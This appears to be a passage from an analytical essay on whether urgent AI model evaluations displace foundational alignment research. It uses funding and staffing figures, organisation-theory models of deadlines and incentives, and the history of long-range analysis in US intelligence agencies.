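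A breakdown of one large funder's grants over several years would be much better evidence than a few headline sums. The obvious choice is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is acknowledged in 120 of the safety papers at the three conferences. The next philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight. If Coefficient Giving's grants for foundational work had fallen while its evaluation grants rose, and its total budget had stayed about the same, that would be a good sign of crowding out. The case for crowding out would be weaker if both kinds of grants had risen.

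Funders can also run short of time. Only a few dozen people worldwide work as grantmakers in AI safety, and they already have more work than they can manage. A rush of urgent proposals for new evaluations could delay a theorist's application even when there is enough money for both, though there is no public record of this happening.

### Did evaluation grow at the expense of theory?

One pattern in the headcount from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* does look like crowding out. Total staff at organisations listed under agent foundations and alignment theory fell from 21 in 2022 to 12 in 2025. The three organisations listed under evaluations all date from 2023, so their total staff rose from zero to 100 over the same period. The 2022 figures are unreliable, because the analysis gives each organisation its present size for every year since it began. The zero for evaluations also leaves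 out METR's work, which started inside ARC before 2023.

Even so, the fall in theory comes from one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where political work replaced most technical research and tests of new models played no obvious part in the change. MIRI is among the oldest alignment groups. The table lists its technical work, with ten staff, as ending in 2024, and the list of non-technical organisations includes MIRI as an advocacy group with five. In the thread under *PSA*, a commenter quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who says that it still has a very small alignment team but mainly tries to make it more likely that there will be enough time to solve the problem.

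Policy has also grown faster than technical research across the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff grew from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while non-technical staff grew from about 100 to 500. Most policy jobs require different skills from alignment theory, but someone who wants to reduce AI risk can choose either. Anyone who blames evaluators for the small number of theorists would have to explain why policy organisations, which added more people, had less effect.

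A small share also doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. Even Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment research, with "a bit of effort" going into fundamentally new methods. He gives no percentage, so it is hard to tell whether he would consider 2% of staff far too little or only somewhat too little.

Training models to behave well may draw more people away from foundational research than evaluation does, but none of these counts isolates it. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that most of what people call alignment research is building training exercises that reward a model for vaguely good behaviour. Christiano replied that his categories already include such work, though he rates its chances of success higher than the commenter does. Companies need this training for each new model, just as they need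 evaluations, so it has deadlines too. If the commenter is right about how much of this work there is, release schedules could be drawing people away from foundational research mainly through training, and a study of evaluators alone would miss most of the effect.

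## Why would urgent work displace long-term work?

Counts of people, papers and grants show how AI safety divides its effort, but not why. Organisation theory and economics can help explain the division, because many other organisations neglect long-term work that everyone in them considers important. Researchers in those fields have traced the neglect to deadlines, rewards, and a cycle in which skipping early work creates more urgent work later. Each explanation rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI safety.

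### Deadlines come first

People usually trace the idea that routine work drives out planning to March and Simon's management classic *Organizations* (1993, first published 1958). It became known as Gresham's law of planning, after the economic rule that bad money drives out good. Routine or "programmed" work is work for which an organisation already has a procedure. Planning is unprogrammed because somebody has to work out what to do first. One explanation, which the blogger Abramowitz quotes, is that people deal with routine tasks first to clear their desks for serious decisions. New tasks keep arriving, so they never get to those decisions.

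Herbert Simon emphasized deadlines more in a later article, *Strategy and organizational evolution* (1993), which Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning* excerpts. Short-term concerns have due dates, so they take up managers' limited attention. Long-range planning can then be neglected even if nobody decides that it matters less.

The argument about deadlines applies to evaluations better than the argument about routine. Running existing tasks on a new model is fairly routine, but working out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes were genuine was not. Both had to be done around the release, whereas a theorist can go a month without progress on a five-year problem and miss no deadline.

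Simon doubted that setting up a separate unit for long-range work would be enough to protect it. Managers and other divisions will keep asking good planners for advice, and those requests have deadlines too. If the planners cut themselves off, the rest of the organisation may ignore their plans. AI safety could easily have the first problem, since evaluators preparing for a release would want to consult a theorist who understands how a model might hide its goals.

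Acquisition Talk's *Gresham's Law of Programming* (2022) reproduces a historical example of testing displacing long-term work, taken from Mark Mandeles's book on the B-52 bomber. Between 1919 and 1926, the technical staff at McCook Field, an American military aviation centre, were heavily committed to fundamental research, while officials in Washington handled procurement. A reorganisation then combined procurement and development to improve coordination. From 1927, the testing and administration that came with procurement took more and more of the staff's time, and long-term work on engines suffered.

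A before-and-after comparison like this would be useful for AI safety, but this one covers only one organisation and gives no staff hours, and other things may also have changed in 1927. It also doesn't show that research and procurement should always be separate. Acquisition Talk points out that Xerox kept its research centre separate and then failed to turn most of the centre's breakthroughs in personal computing into products.

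### How much time is left?

Doing urgent work first does little harm if plenty of time is left afterwards. An invented example shows how quickly that time can run out. Suppose ten researchers each work 46 weeks a year, which gives the team 460 person-weeks. Each evaluation takes 12 person-weeks, say four people for three weeks. The last column of the table assumes that the team loses two more weeks per evaluation because people need time to get back into the work they left.

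| Models tested in a year | Weeks spent on evaluations | Weeks left for other research | Weeks left if each interruption costs two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 340 (74%) | 320 (70%) |
| 20 | 240 | 220 (48%) | 180 (39%) |
| 30 | 360 | 100 (22%) | 40 (9%) |

Each extra release takes the same number of weeks, which is a growing share of the team's remaining research time. Ignoring interruptions, going from 10 releases to 20 cuts the time for other research by 35%, and going from 20 to 30 cuts the remainder by 55%. With interruptions included, 30 releases leave the team less research time than one person has in a year. The team would have to spend some of that time replacing tests that models have saturated, so it might have none left for foundational work.

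The remaining weeks may also be hard to use. If the team shares the testing equally, each researcher spends 36 weeks on 12 of the 30 evaluations. The other ten weeks are split into gaps that average less than a week. A gap that short might be enough to tidy up a paper, but it is not enough to get far with a new theory.

Real teams may not be in this position. METR reports on far fewer than thirty models a year. Company safety teams test all of their employer's models and are more likely to be this busy. The 12-week figure could also be much too high or too low, since evaluators do not publish their hours.

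### People do what their employer can measure

Researchers might favour evaluations even without a deadline. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents argued that a fixed salary would be better because teachers paid by test scores would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not cover.

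In the simplest version of the model, an employee chooses how much effort to put into a measured task (*t*₁) and an unmeasured one (*t*₂). The employee's personal cost, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total effort. The employer benefits from both tasks but sees only *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, the effort on the first task plus random error. The employer pays a wage of *αx* + *β*, where *α* is the reward for each unit of measured performance and *β* is a fixed salary.

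Now suppose that both tasks could carry a reward, *α*₁ and *α*₂. The employee will divide her effort between them only if

*α*₁ = *α*₂ = *C*′(*t*₁ + *t*₂),

where *C*′ is the cost of a little more effort. An extra hour costs her the same whichever task it goes to. If it earned more on the first task, she would move hours there until she had none left for the second. But the employer cannot reward what nobody can measure, so *α*₂ is zero. An employer who needs both tasks done must therefore set *α*₁ to zero as well and pay a fixed salary.

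A fixed salary works only if people will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that employees enjoy working up to a point, and that up to that point they will divide their time as the employer asks. The argument for a fixed salary also requires that the job be worth nothing without the unmeasured task. Under these conditions, any reward for the measured task, however small, does harm. In practice, most people would not drop a task they cared about for a tiny bonus.

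If the employer can split the work between two people, one should do the tasks that are easy to measure and the other should do the rest. The employer can then reward the first person strongly without drawing effort away from the second person's tasks. The second person should have weaker incentives and a somewhat lighter workload. This holds even if the two people are equally good at everything. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide tasks. For example, a factory cannot easily have one worker produce the output and another supply its quality.

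If the invented team split the work, eight researchers could test all thirty releases in 45 weeks each. The other two would have 92 uninterrupted weeks between them, compared with 40 for the whole team when everyone shares the testing and loses time to interruptions.

An employer can also protect a task by banning whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to personal business during working hours. An employer can forbid private telephone calls more easily than limit them to 2% of the day, and has the strongest reason to forbid them when the main job is hard to measure. A theory group could refuse all release testing, as ARC in effect does. It might turn down some useful tests, but it would not have to argue about each request.

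The paper's evidence comes from other industries. In the electronic components industry, the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants usually got no explicit bonus for profit or sales. Both patterns fit the model, because employees without strong incentives have less reason to neglect things like customers' goodwill. Neither pattern directly shows how people divide their time.

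In AI safety, evaluations are easier to measure than theory, since they end in a finished report and theory often does not. It is much less clear whether anyone rewards researchers more for the measurable work. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though its staff might still gain reputation or influence from them. If researchers have fixed salaries and managers who value both kinds of work equally, this model does not predict crowding out. Nobody appears to have studied how promotions, pay and grants in AI safety depend on each kind of work, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

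### How a busy year can become permanent

By this reasoning, the damage should end when the rush does. If the hypothetical team tests thirty models one year and ten the next, its researchers get their 340 weeks back. But in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, Repenning (2001) described how researchers might not regain that time even after the rush ends.

"Fire fighting" here means moving engineers at short notice to fix problems that turn up late in a product's development. Repenning modelled a company that launches one product a year and takes two years to develop each. One product is therefore always in an early phase, which includes work such as finding out what customers want, while another is in design and testing. When there are too few engineers, the product closest to launch gets them, because a missed launch does visible damage to the company and its managers.

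Skipping early work does nothing to this year's launch, but it means that more goes wrong when the next product reaches the design phase. Fixing those mistakes takes engineers away from the early work on the product after that. In a simplified version of the model, this gives a recurrence, an equation that links each year to the one before:

*f*ₛ = [*K* − *D* / (1 − *p* − *q*(1 − *f*ₛ₋₁))] / *C*

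Here *f*ₛ is the share of planned early work that the company completes in year *s*. If the right-hand side comes out below 0 or above 1, *f*ₛ is 0 or 1. The other letters stand for the following:

- *K* is the number of tasks the engineers can do in a year.
- *C* and *D* are the numbers of early tasks and design tasks that each product needs.
- *p* is the share of design tasks that go wrong even when the company has done all the early work.
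- *q* is the extra share that go wrong when it has done none.

The fraction in square brackets is the total number of attempts the design work takes, including repeats. For instance, if a fifth of attempts fail, 100 tasks will take 100/0.8 = 125 attempts. The remaining capacity goes to early work.

The recurrence can have two stable states, one in which the company does all of its early work every year (*f* = 1) and one in which it does none (*f* = 0). A company in either state returns to it after a small disturbance. Between them is a tipping point, where the share of early work completed stays the same from year to year, but after any disturbance it moves further away each year. In Repenning's illustration, a company that completes 60% of its early work one year will complete about 70% the next year and almost 95% the year after. A company that completes 40% will complete only about 25%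 the next year, and eventually none.

A single bad year can push an organization past the tipping point. Repenning simulated a company that was doing nearly all of its early work and gave it one unusually large project. The company recovered when the project needed 20% more tasks than usual, but at 25% more it never recovered, even though its workload returned to normal the following year.

The trap exists only if capacity lies within a certain range:

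*C* + *D* / (1 − *p*) ≤ *K* ≤ *D* / (1 − *p* − *q*)

The trap exists only if the company has enough engineers to do everything when it does the early work properly, but too few to cope with all the mistakes when it doesn't. With more engineers it always recovers, and with fewer it drifts towards doing no early work even without a bad year. If early work takes more effort than it saves, no number of engineers meets both conditions, so there is no trap.

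Within the range, spare capacity moves the tipping point further from the good state, so the company can survive a larger shock. But to be completely safe, it would need enough engineers to manage without any early work, and it would then lose the staff savings that early work was supposed to bring.

Repenning also argued that managers do not learn to avoid the trap because moving engineers to a product in trouble helps it quickly and visibly, while the harm to later products is delayed and hard to trace. When managers then see engineers skipping early work, they may conclude that the engineers are lazy or undisciplined. The managers respond with more reporting or more demanding targets, which use up spare capacity and make the trap worse.

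The model shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. Its support comes partly from case studies of companies. In one, a manager said, "We are starving the ensuing model years to make the one we are on." *Tipping point failure and robustness in single development projects* later found that similar dynamics can trap a single project, so a company can get stuck even without a series of overlapping products.

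### Would this happen in AI safety?

Evaluations do not always compete with foundational research for staff. A biologist hired to write questions about laboratory procedures probably would not otherwise work on alignment theory, and the same is true of many cyber testers and software engineers. Testing for deception, however, requires people who have thought hard about how a misaligned model would behave, so it plausibly does compete with alignment research for staff. It is unknown how many of the people who run these tests would otherwise do foundational work.

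Urgent work may also not displace long-term work, because budgets can grow with demand. The hypothetical team needs 240 more weeks of testing when releases rise from ten a year to thirty. Six new full-time evaluators could do that without taking any of the existing researchers' time. Paying six people does not look like a serious obstacle, given METR's recent hiring and the promises by six large companies to pay for outside auditors. Finding and training evaluators may be harder, so senior researchers might still be busier than before even if the budget keeps up with demand.

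The two kinds of work might also help each other. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, if doing the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier for the same person, an employer should reward the measured task more, because that encourages both. It is not enough for the results of the two tasks to be more valuable together. For example, if an evaluation uncovers a strange new form of deception, research into deception may become more valuable, but someone still has to be free to do it, and the evaluator has no more time than before.

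Repenning's trap also requires that neglecting foundational research now makes evaluations harder later. This is plausible but untested. If ARC's approach worked, evaluators could estimate the risk of failures too rare for random testing to find. Without something like it, they may need more and more work to find out whether a model's good behavior conceals a problem. But the effect would take much longer to appear than in a company that launches a product every year. Even Christiano thinks ARC will probably not reach its most ambitious goals in time, so for most of the next few years, evaluations would probably be about as hard whether or not ARC existed.

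The trap fits another kind of neglected work much better, building new tests between releases. An evaluator who is too busy testing this month's model to write harder tasks will have more trouble with the next model, perhaps within weeks. Foundational research could still suffer if the evaluator then borrowed alignment researchers to deal with the backlog. Then giving evaluators enough time to maintain their tests might protect foundational research, even if the evaluators did none of it themselves.

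## What happened to long-term analysis in intelligence agencies?

In American intelligence agencies, the same analyst often has to write both daily reports and long-range studies. A manager can move her from one to the other without hiring or dismissing anyone, so daily reports should crowd out long-range studies more easily than AI evaluation would crowd out the work of a separate theory group. Reviewers have complained since at least the 1960s that daily reports displace long-range studies. There is good reason to believe them, but it is much harder to show that the agencies failed at anything as a result.

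### Two products and their readers

The President's Daily Brief is the most prestigious piece of current intelligence. In 1976, the Senate's Church Committee reported that the CIA also prepared a daily paper for Cabinet-level officials and another for the wider defence and foreign affairs departments. An item in a daily paper may be one paragraph long, and it is due that day.

Most analysts use "strategic intelligence" for any in-depth or long-range study. Heidenrich (2007), in *The State of Strategic Intelligence*, insists that it means only the intelligence a government needs to make and carry out a strategy, even a short-term one. His best example is a group of young American economists in London during the Second World War. They had studied the German war economy in detail, and on their advice Allied bombers attacked fighter-aircraft factories and then oil production. By the end of 1944,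 the fuel shortage had all but grounded the German air force. Other people had already thought of bombing the oil plants, but the economists' evidence helped persuade the commanders.

An ordinary strategic study is more modest, typically a few pages that stay useful for at least six months. No one expects it on a particular day, and an official may throw it away unread.

The difference in readers affects careers. The anthropologist Rob Johnston interviewed hundreds of people in and around the agencies for the CIA's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005). One analyst told him that a colleague with a single paragraph in a daily brief would get more recognition than the writer of a 12-page study. Another said they could have spent a fifth of the week on longer papers but saw no reason to, because only people who wrote for the daily briefs moved into management. A third said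 that quantity could be counted but questioned how anyone would measure quality.

This closely resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which employees neglect whatever their employer cannot measure. Johnston recorded what analysts believed about promotion but did not check who was promoted. Still, the belief alone could change what they chose to write.

Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA, told the Senate Select Committee that almost every agency had to have a publication that reached the White House every morning.

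### The complaint in 1976

The Senate Select Committee called the problem the "current events" syndrome. Officials wanted more coverage of more topics, and CIA analysts spent much of their effort keeping up. They also felt they had to compete for speed with the raw reports officials received directly. In the committee's view, this led to "incremental analysis", in which analysts focus on the newest information and overlook what they already know.

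The committee's example came from a 1966 internal CIA report. In the early 1960s, the agency's China specialists had so many translated broadcasts and other reports to read each day that they gave too little thought to a much larger development, the slow split between China and the Soviet Union.

In-depth analysis also suffered for reasons other than deadlines. The CIA had several hundred very senior posts, but almost none were mainly for analysis, so its best analysts had to become supervisors to advance. It had also ended its reference surveys of foreign countries in 1974 for lack of resources. But the analysts were beginning to pay more attention to long-term subjects such as food supplies and pollution. The committee gave no figures for how the analysts' use of time had changed.

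### Cuts and crises in the 1990s

When the Cold War ended, the agencies lost staff while officials kept asking more of them. According to Ex-Patt Magazine (2013), a student publication, the CIA cut its workforce by 25%. The magazine quotes Richard Russell, a CIA analyst at the time, who said that his colleagues were exhausted from working on one crisis after another and neglected longer-term research.

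A 25% staff cut can reduce long-term work by much more than 25%. Suppose that 100 analysts spend 60% of their time on long-term studies and the other 40% on work with deadlines. If the agency loses 25 analysts and the work with deadlines still takes 40 people's time, the time left for long-term studies falls from 60 people's worth to 35, a drop of 42%.

In September 2002, Davis, in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, compared six reviews of American intelligence. Congressional bodies, think tanks and official commissions had published them between 1996 and 1998, so none of them was a reaction to the attacks of September 11. They described three changes in the CIA's analytic directorate:

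- It had fewer analysts, who were less experienced and changed subjects more often.
- It produced many fewer in-depth studies and put more time into daily publications.
- It moved people to subjects such as terrorism, weapons proliferation and organised crime, which left fewer to follow individual countries and regions.

Most of the reviewers wanted to reverse these changes. A commission on missile threats, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, warned that long-term subjects went "on the back burner with each crisis". It wanted the agencies either to do less near-term work or to get more money. A task force of the Twentieth Century Fund, a think tank, proposed doubling the budget for analysis, even if the agencies had to collect less information to pay for it. Several reviewers also wanted to let analysts win promotion without becoming managers.

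Two of the reviews were more favourable to urgent work. Staff of the House intelligence committee praised the CIA's specialised centres, where analysts directly supported operations against terrorists and drug traffickers. A Council on Foreign Relations task force doubted that government analysts were better than academics at studying familiar subjects and broad trends over the long term. It thought the analysts should concentrate on current intelligence, where their secret information was more likely to be useful.

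Davis also noticed that the CIA's leaders were clearer about what analysts should do more of than about what they should do less of. Telling analysts to write more long-term studies would not have achieved much if they still had to fill the same daily papers.

### After September 11 and Iraq

The attacks of September 2001 again increased the demand for urgent work. Davis reported that the CIA moved many people into counter-terrorism and put some of its plans for deeper analysis on hold. By 2013, according to Ex-Patt Magazine, the agency's Counterterrorism Center had grown from about 300 people at the time of the attacks to about 2,000, a tenth of the CIA's workforce.

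Heidenrich writes that the official commission on the attacks and the later one on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction both found strategic intelligence deficient. The weapons commission reported that analysts and managers throughout the agencies were frustrated that they could not find time for long-term research. It also found that agencies often rewarded analysts for how many pieces they wrote, which agrees with what Johnston had heard. The agencies responded partly by setting up units for long-term work.

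Heidenrich blamed inexperience as well as deadlines. By 2006, about half of the analysts in the American agencies had less than five years' experience. Michael Hayden told Congress that the CIA had ten analysts with less than four years' experience for every one with more than ten. Many of the newcomers had never learned to write a strategic study, so a free month would not have been enough for them to write one. An agency that stops doing long-term research eventually loses the people who could teach it. This is a version of Repenning's trap, in which skipping work now makes later work harder.

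Heidenrich also criticized the long-term studies themselves. He thought too many of them offered only "context", which busy officials had little reason to read, instead of helping the government carry out a strategy. If he was right, officials may have preferred the daily papers partly because the long-term studies were not very good.

### From 60% to 20–25%

An analyst quoted in Heidenrich's article said that the share of their time available for long-term products had fallen from 60% to between 20% and 25% over about 15 years. Heidenrich took the quotation from Johnston's study, which he describes as a survey of hundreds of analysts, but the figures are one person's recollection, not a survey result.

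Johnston began his research for the CIA four days after the September 11 attacks. He conducted 489 interviews, 345 with current or retired intelligence professionals and the rest with academics, technology researchers and people who used intelligence. CIA staff introduced him to some interviewees, and the people he met recommended others. He also approached some without an introduction, to reduce the risk of hearing only from a circle of like-minded friends. Only four people refused to take part.

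He asked everyone about the nature of intelligence, the way they analysed information, the production cycle, and errors and failures. His other questions depended on the person's job. He lists no standard question about how people divided their time, so he could not have calculated the average share spent on long-term work or how it had changed.

Other analysts gave quite different figures. One had about 30% of the working week for self-initiated products, and another, at what the analyst called a "slow desk", had perhaps 60% or more. The fall from 60% could therefore reflect a move to a busier desk. People also tend to acquire other duties over 15 years. The interview took place between 2001 and 2005, so the comparison goes back to the late 1980s, when the agencies had more staff.

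Staff cuts alone would not explain such a large fall. In the invented agency above, cutting a quarter of the staff reduces the share of time for long-term work from 60% to 47%. To bring it down to 20–25%, the other work would also have to grow by 40–50%. That is possible given the crises of the 1990s, but nobody appears to have published how analysts' hours were divided.

Johnston's broader finding is more reliable. Most of the analysts he interviewed said time was one of their greatest constraints, and they described a shift towards short-term issues throughout the agencies. He also observed 325 analysts at work, and this supported the complaint about time. A slight majority of managers agreed that the lack of time did harm, though they disagreed about whether officials wanted longer papers. Johnston warned that he had no comparable study from before the attacks and that his findings might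 not generalise without more quantitative research.

It is also unclear when the decline began. Heidenrich recalls that officials were eager for strategic intelligence during the Cold War, and he dates the collapse to the years after it. But the Church Committee was already complaining of neglect in 1976, about a decade before Johnston's analyst had 60% of the week free. Long-term work may have recovered in between, or it may have varied from office to office. It is also possible that analysts in every decade believe their predecessors had more time to think.

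### Did displacement cause failures?

Neglecting long-term work does not always cause an agency to fail. The cases in this table come from the Senate Select Committee, except the Indian nuclear tests, which come from Davis.

| Case | What happened | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Sino-Soviet split, early 1960s | China specialists gave it too little thought | They were immersed in daily reports |
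| Cuba, 1962 | Some analysts judged that the Soviet Union would not send missiles | They thought such a move would be out of character |
| Vietnam War | Pessimistic CIA estimates had little or no effect on policy | Officials did not act on them |
| Arab–Israeli war, 1973 | Most of the agencies thought an Arab attack unlikely | They assumed it would be irrational, and analysts focused too much on the latest reports |
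| Indian nuclear tests, 1998 | The agencies did not expect them | There were too few experts, among other causes |

Only the Sino-Soviet case is mainly about daily work displacing long-term thought, and even that case is uncertain. Ex-Patt Magazine lists the Sino-Soviet split among the correct predictions of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which wrote long-range assessments. If the magazine is right, another part of the CIA predicted the split that the China specialists had missed, and the government may have lost very little.

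In the Cuban case, analysts wrongly assumed that the other side would behave sensibly, at a time when long-term analysis had powerful supporters. Sherman Kent, whom Heidenrich treats as a founder of the discipline, was running the Office of National Estimates. More time for research does not help much if everyone is confident in an assumption like that. The Vietnam estimates were apparently right, and officials ignored them, but the source for this was the head of the CIA's analytic directorate, who had an interest in blaming policymakers.

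Intelligence agencies did some long-term analysis before September 11. Analysts told Johnston that they had been warning officials about militant Islamists for years. They also had reason to defend their work, but if they were right, more long-term warnings might have had no more effect than the earlier ones. Heidenrich himself cites Iraq as an example of secret information that turned out to be inaccurate. An analyst with another month might have discovered this, or written a longer paper based on the same bad information.

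Haste can also cause wrong assumptions, so these explanations partly overlap. Johnston found that analysts usually began by reading what their agency had already published on a subject, then looked for new information that fitted it. This saved time but made them less likely to notice when the agency had been wrong. Several said they had no time to test competing explanations. They were also reluctant to contradict their agency's published position because they might lose the trust of colleagues and officials, and having more time would not have removed that fear.

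Post-mortems are a poor way to tell whether neglecting long-term analysis causes intelligence failures, because people write them mostly after failures. If long-term analysis is always short of time, reviewers will find that shortage before every failure, but it will have preceded every success too. A better test would compare how often events surprised busy desks and slow ones. Johnston's study for the CIA recommended measuring accuracy and surprise in roughly this way, because the agencies had no baseline of analytic performance. The evidence that current work displaced strategic work is fairly good, but without a baseline there is only weak evidence that this caused any particular failure.

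### The case for current work

Robert Gates, who ran the CIA from 1991 to 1993, thought that analysts had had too little contact with the people they served. During the Cold War, many seldom spoke to officials, because somebody else delivered the morning briefing. Gates wanted them "down in the trenches with the policymakers", where they could learn what the government was trying to do and when it had to decide. An analyst who doesn't know this may study the wrong subject or finish too late. One of the six reviews that Davis compared, a 1996 report by a commission on the agencies' roles and capabilities, also recommended closer contact.

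Officials seem to agree. CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), an anthology for new officials and intelligence officers, reports that many policymakers wanted regular contact and analysts who understood their particular needs and deadlines, and that general, routine papers served them less well. Heidenrich, despite his complaints, credits close support with helping American forces capture Saddam Hussein.

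Analysts can also learn from daily work. Davis advised them to use the reports they read each day to learn how politics or the drug trade in a country normally works. On this view, current and strategic intelligence are partly complements, since an analyst who follows a country every day will be better prepared to write a long study of it. But she may not get the time to write one.

The argument over how close analysts should be to officials goes back at least to 1949. Kent initially worried more about officials influencing analysts than about analysts becoming isolated. Late in his career he thought contact with officials mattered more, because an official who does not know and trust an analyst may ignore her warning.

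Heidenrich argued that the agencies had overcorrected and were letting officials' immediate requests set nearly all of their priorities, though he did not want to isolate the analysts again. Many officials plan only weeks or months ahead and have never asked to set those priorities. They expect the agencies to know what officials will need later. Quick answers also depend on earlier research, so an agency that only answers questions will gradually get worse at answering them.

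Much of this disagreement disappears if analysts can work closely with officials without writing for the daily brief. The wartime economists worked closely with military commanders and also did deep research. The 1996 commission that recommended closer contact also wanted analysts to travel, learn languages and remain specialists for longer. This is difficult in practice because an official who knows an analyst well will probably ask her more questions, most of them urgent.

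### How far does this apply to AI safety?

Company safety teams most closely resemble the intelligence agencies, because their managers can move people from alignment research to testing before a release. Company leaders and sometimes a government read an evaluation, while a foundational project may have no readers that important. Staff may also believe, as Johnston's analysts did, that work their superiors notice is better for their careers.

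The comparison is weaker for the rest of the field because evaluators and theorists often have different employers. METR cannot reassign a mathematician at ARC. It could try to hire her, but she could refuse. An intelligence analyst whose manager wants a paragraph by the evening has much less choice. The skills also differ more. Someone who knows Iran well can write either a daily item or a long study about it, whereas many cyber testers could not do alignment theory.

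AI safety has been growing, whereas the CIA reportedly lost a quarter of its workforce after the Cold War. A growing field is less likely to suffer the kind of decline Heidenrich described, but the CIA's experience suggests that taking in many beginners requires a lot of teaching.

In one respect, foundational research may be easier to neglect than strategic intelligence. A good study of Iran can help an official this year, even if she did not ask for it. Work on aligning much more capable systems may have no user until those systems exist. A company that judges research by its usefulness to current products therefore has little reason to protect that work, though a philanthropist who funds a theory group can decide to wait for it to become useful.

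The agencies' experience also shows why AI companies should record how staff spend their time as they go. Johnston's analyst had to remember how they had spent the working week 15 years earlier, but company safety teams could ask their researchers every year how many weeks they had spent on model releases.

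## What did intelligence agencies do to protect long-term analysis, and did it last?

American officials have usually tried to protect long-term analysis by giving it to a separate group. Several of these groups lasted for decades, and some wrote good forecasts. Separation gave their staff more time to think, but it did not ensure that anyone read their work. A new director or secretary could also close a group quickly.

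### The Office of National Estimates

The CIA set up the Office of National Estimates in 1950 to write National Intelligence Estimates, joint judgements by the intelligence agencies on large questions such as the Soviet Union's aims. Other parts of the CIA wrote the daily intelligence papers. Sherman Kent, who ran the office for most of its life, also kept some distance from officials. He wanted analysts to stand behind decision-makers "with the book opened at the right page", as Griffin quotes him in *Estimating the estimators*.

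Heidenrich says this distance gave Cold War analysts time to learn their craft. He thinks the arrangement worked because the readers already knew the subject. Every president from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush had been an adult when he watched the Cold War begin, so the agencies only had to add to that knowledge.

William Colby, then head of the CIA, abolished the office in 1973. *Seeking for Strategy* (Treverton, 2018) quotes his reasons. He sensed an "ivory-tower mentality" among the senior analysts, many of whom had spent most of their careers at the CIA and shared fixed views that clashed with the Pentagon's. He also blamed President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger for excluding them from some sensitive negotiations, so the office was out of touch partly because the White House had shut it out. The analysts may also have disagreed with the Pentagon because they were right rather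 than stubborn.

### The National Intelligence Council

Colby replaced the office with a group of national intelligence officers, who each covered a region or subject and reported directly to him. In 1979 the group became the National Intelligence Council. By 2017 the council had 17 of these officers and about 150 staff in total, most of them on loan from the CIA and other agencies.

The council still wrote estimates, but it was supposed to stay closer to the people who used them. Treverton, who chaired it until 2017, says his predecessors worried constantly about staying relevant because they knew why the earlier office had closed. They tried to make estimates shorter and easier to read, and one chair set a limit of twenty pages. They also came to see the officers, who could speak at meetings, as more useful than the estimates.

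Being closer to officials did not guarantee influence. An October 1990 estimate correctly predicted the break-up of Yugoslavia, but Treverton says it had virtually no effect on American policy. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the council wrote two papers on the difficulties the United States would face there afterwards. They were overlooked in the furor over the council's estimate of Iraq's weapons, which it had written in three weeks and stated with too much confidence.

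In 2004, Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate the agencies. The council became part of ODNI and, to its surprise, took over supplying current intelligence to the committees where the president's senior security officials meet. In 2016 it produced about 700 papers, and more than half were memoranda to senior White House staff that came directly out of those meetings. Treverton says this work crowded out time for strategic analysis.

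If the 17 officers shared the memoranda equally, each wrote at least 20 a year, or about one every two and a half weeks. That load seems manageable, though it leaves out the meetings, and a memorandum for a White House committee probably could not wait. Treverton does not say how many hours this work took or how many memoranda officers wrote before 2004. He says some of the memoranda raised strategic questions, such as how Vladimir Putin would respond to an American action. His account is credible because he ran the council, but it does not show how much strategic work the agencies lost.

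This case is the closest to the worry about AI evaluations. The council did less strategic analysis without anyone deciding that it should. After Congress reorganised the agencies for other reasons, the people who did that analysis also had to answer urgent requests.

### A protected unit inside the council

In 2005, the commission on Iraq's supposed weapons, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, recommended a long-term analysis unit that would shield its analysts from daily demands. It wanted to put the unit under the National Intelligence Council, which had just started to receive many more of those demands.

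The council created a Long-Range Analysis Unit, which seems to be the closest it came to what the commission had asked for. The unit later became the Strategic Futures Group. A small unit could do some in-depth research itself, but it could not free up time for analysts in the rest of the agencies.

The group's main product was *Global Trends*, a report on how the world might change over roughly the next two decades. The council had started the series in 1997 as a classified experiment, then made it public and published a new edition about every four years. For the 2017 edition, its officers travelled to more than 30 countries and consulted about 2,000 people. The group also worked on subjects that did not fit any one officer's job, such as food, water and health. Treverton says the American aid agency and other departments valued the council's public papers on such subjects because they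 could share them with outside experts and foreign governments.

It is less clear that other intelligence analysts used *Global Trends*. Stimson and Habeck (2016), in *Reforming Intelligence*, called it an exception to the agencies' short-term thinking but suspected that it had little influence inside them. They pointed out that no published National Intelligence Estimate had ever cited it, though this is weak evidence because most estimates are secret. Stimson and Habeck also thought that the reports dwelt on current problems and too often assumed that trends would continue in a straight line. If they were right, relieving the writers of daily work did not stop them from focusing on current problems.

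Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, closed the group in August 2025 as part of a reorganisation that ODNI (2025) said would shrink the office by over 40% and save more than $700 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* says this group was closed because it had neglected its purpose and officials had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team rejected a finished draft of the 2025 report, saying it broke professional standards and ran counter to the president's national security priorities. The fact sheet does not say which passages were at fault. It lists expected savings for several other closures but not for this one, so money was probably not the main reason.

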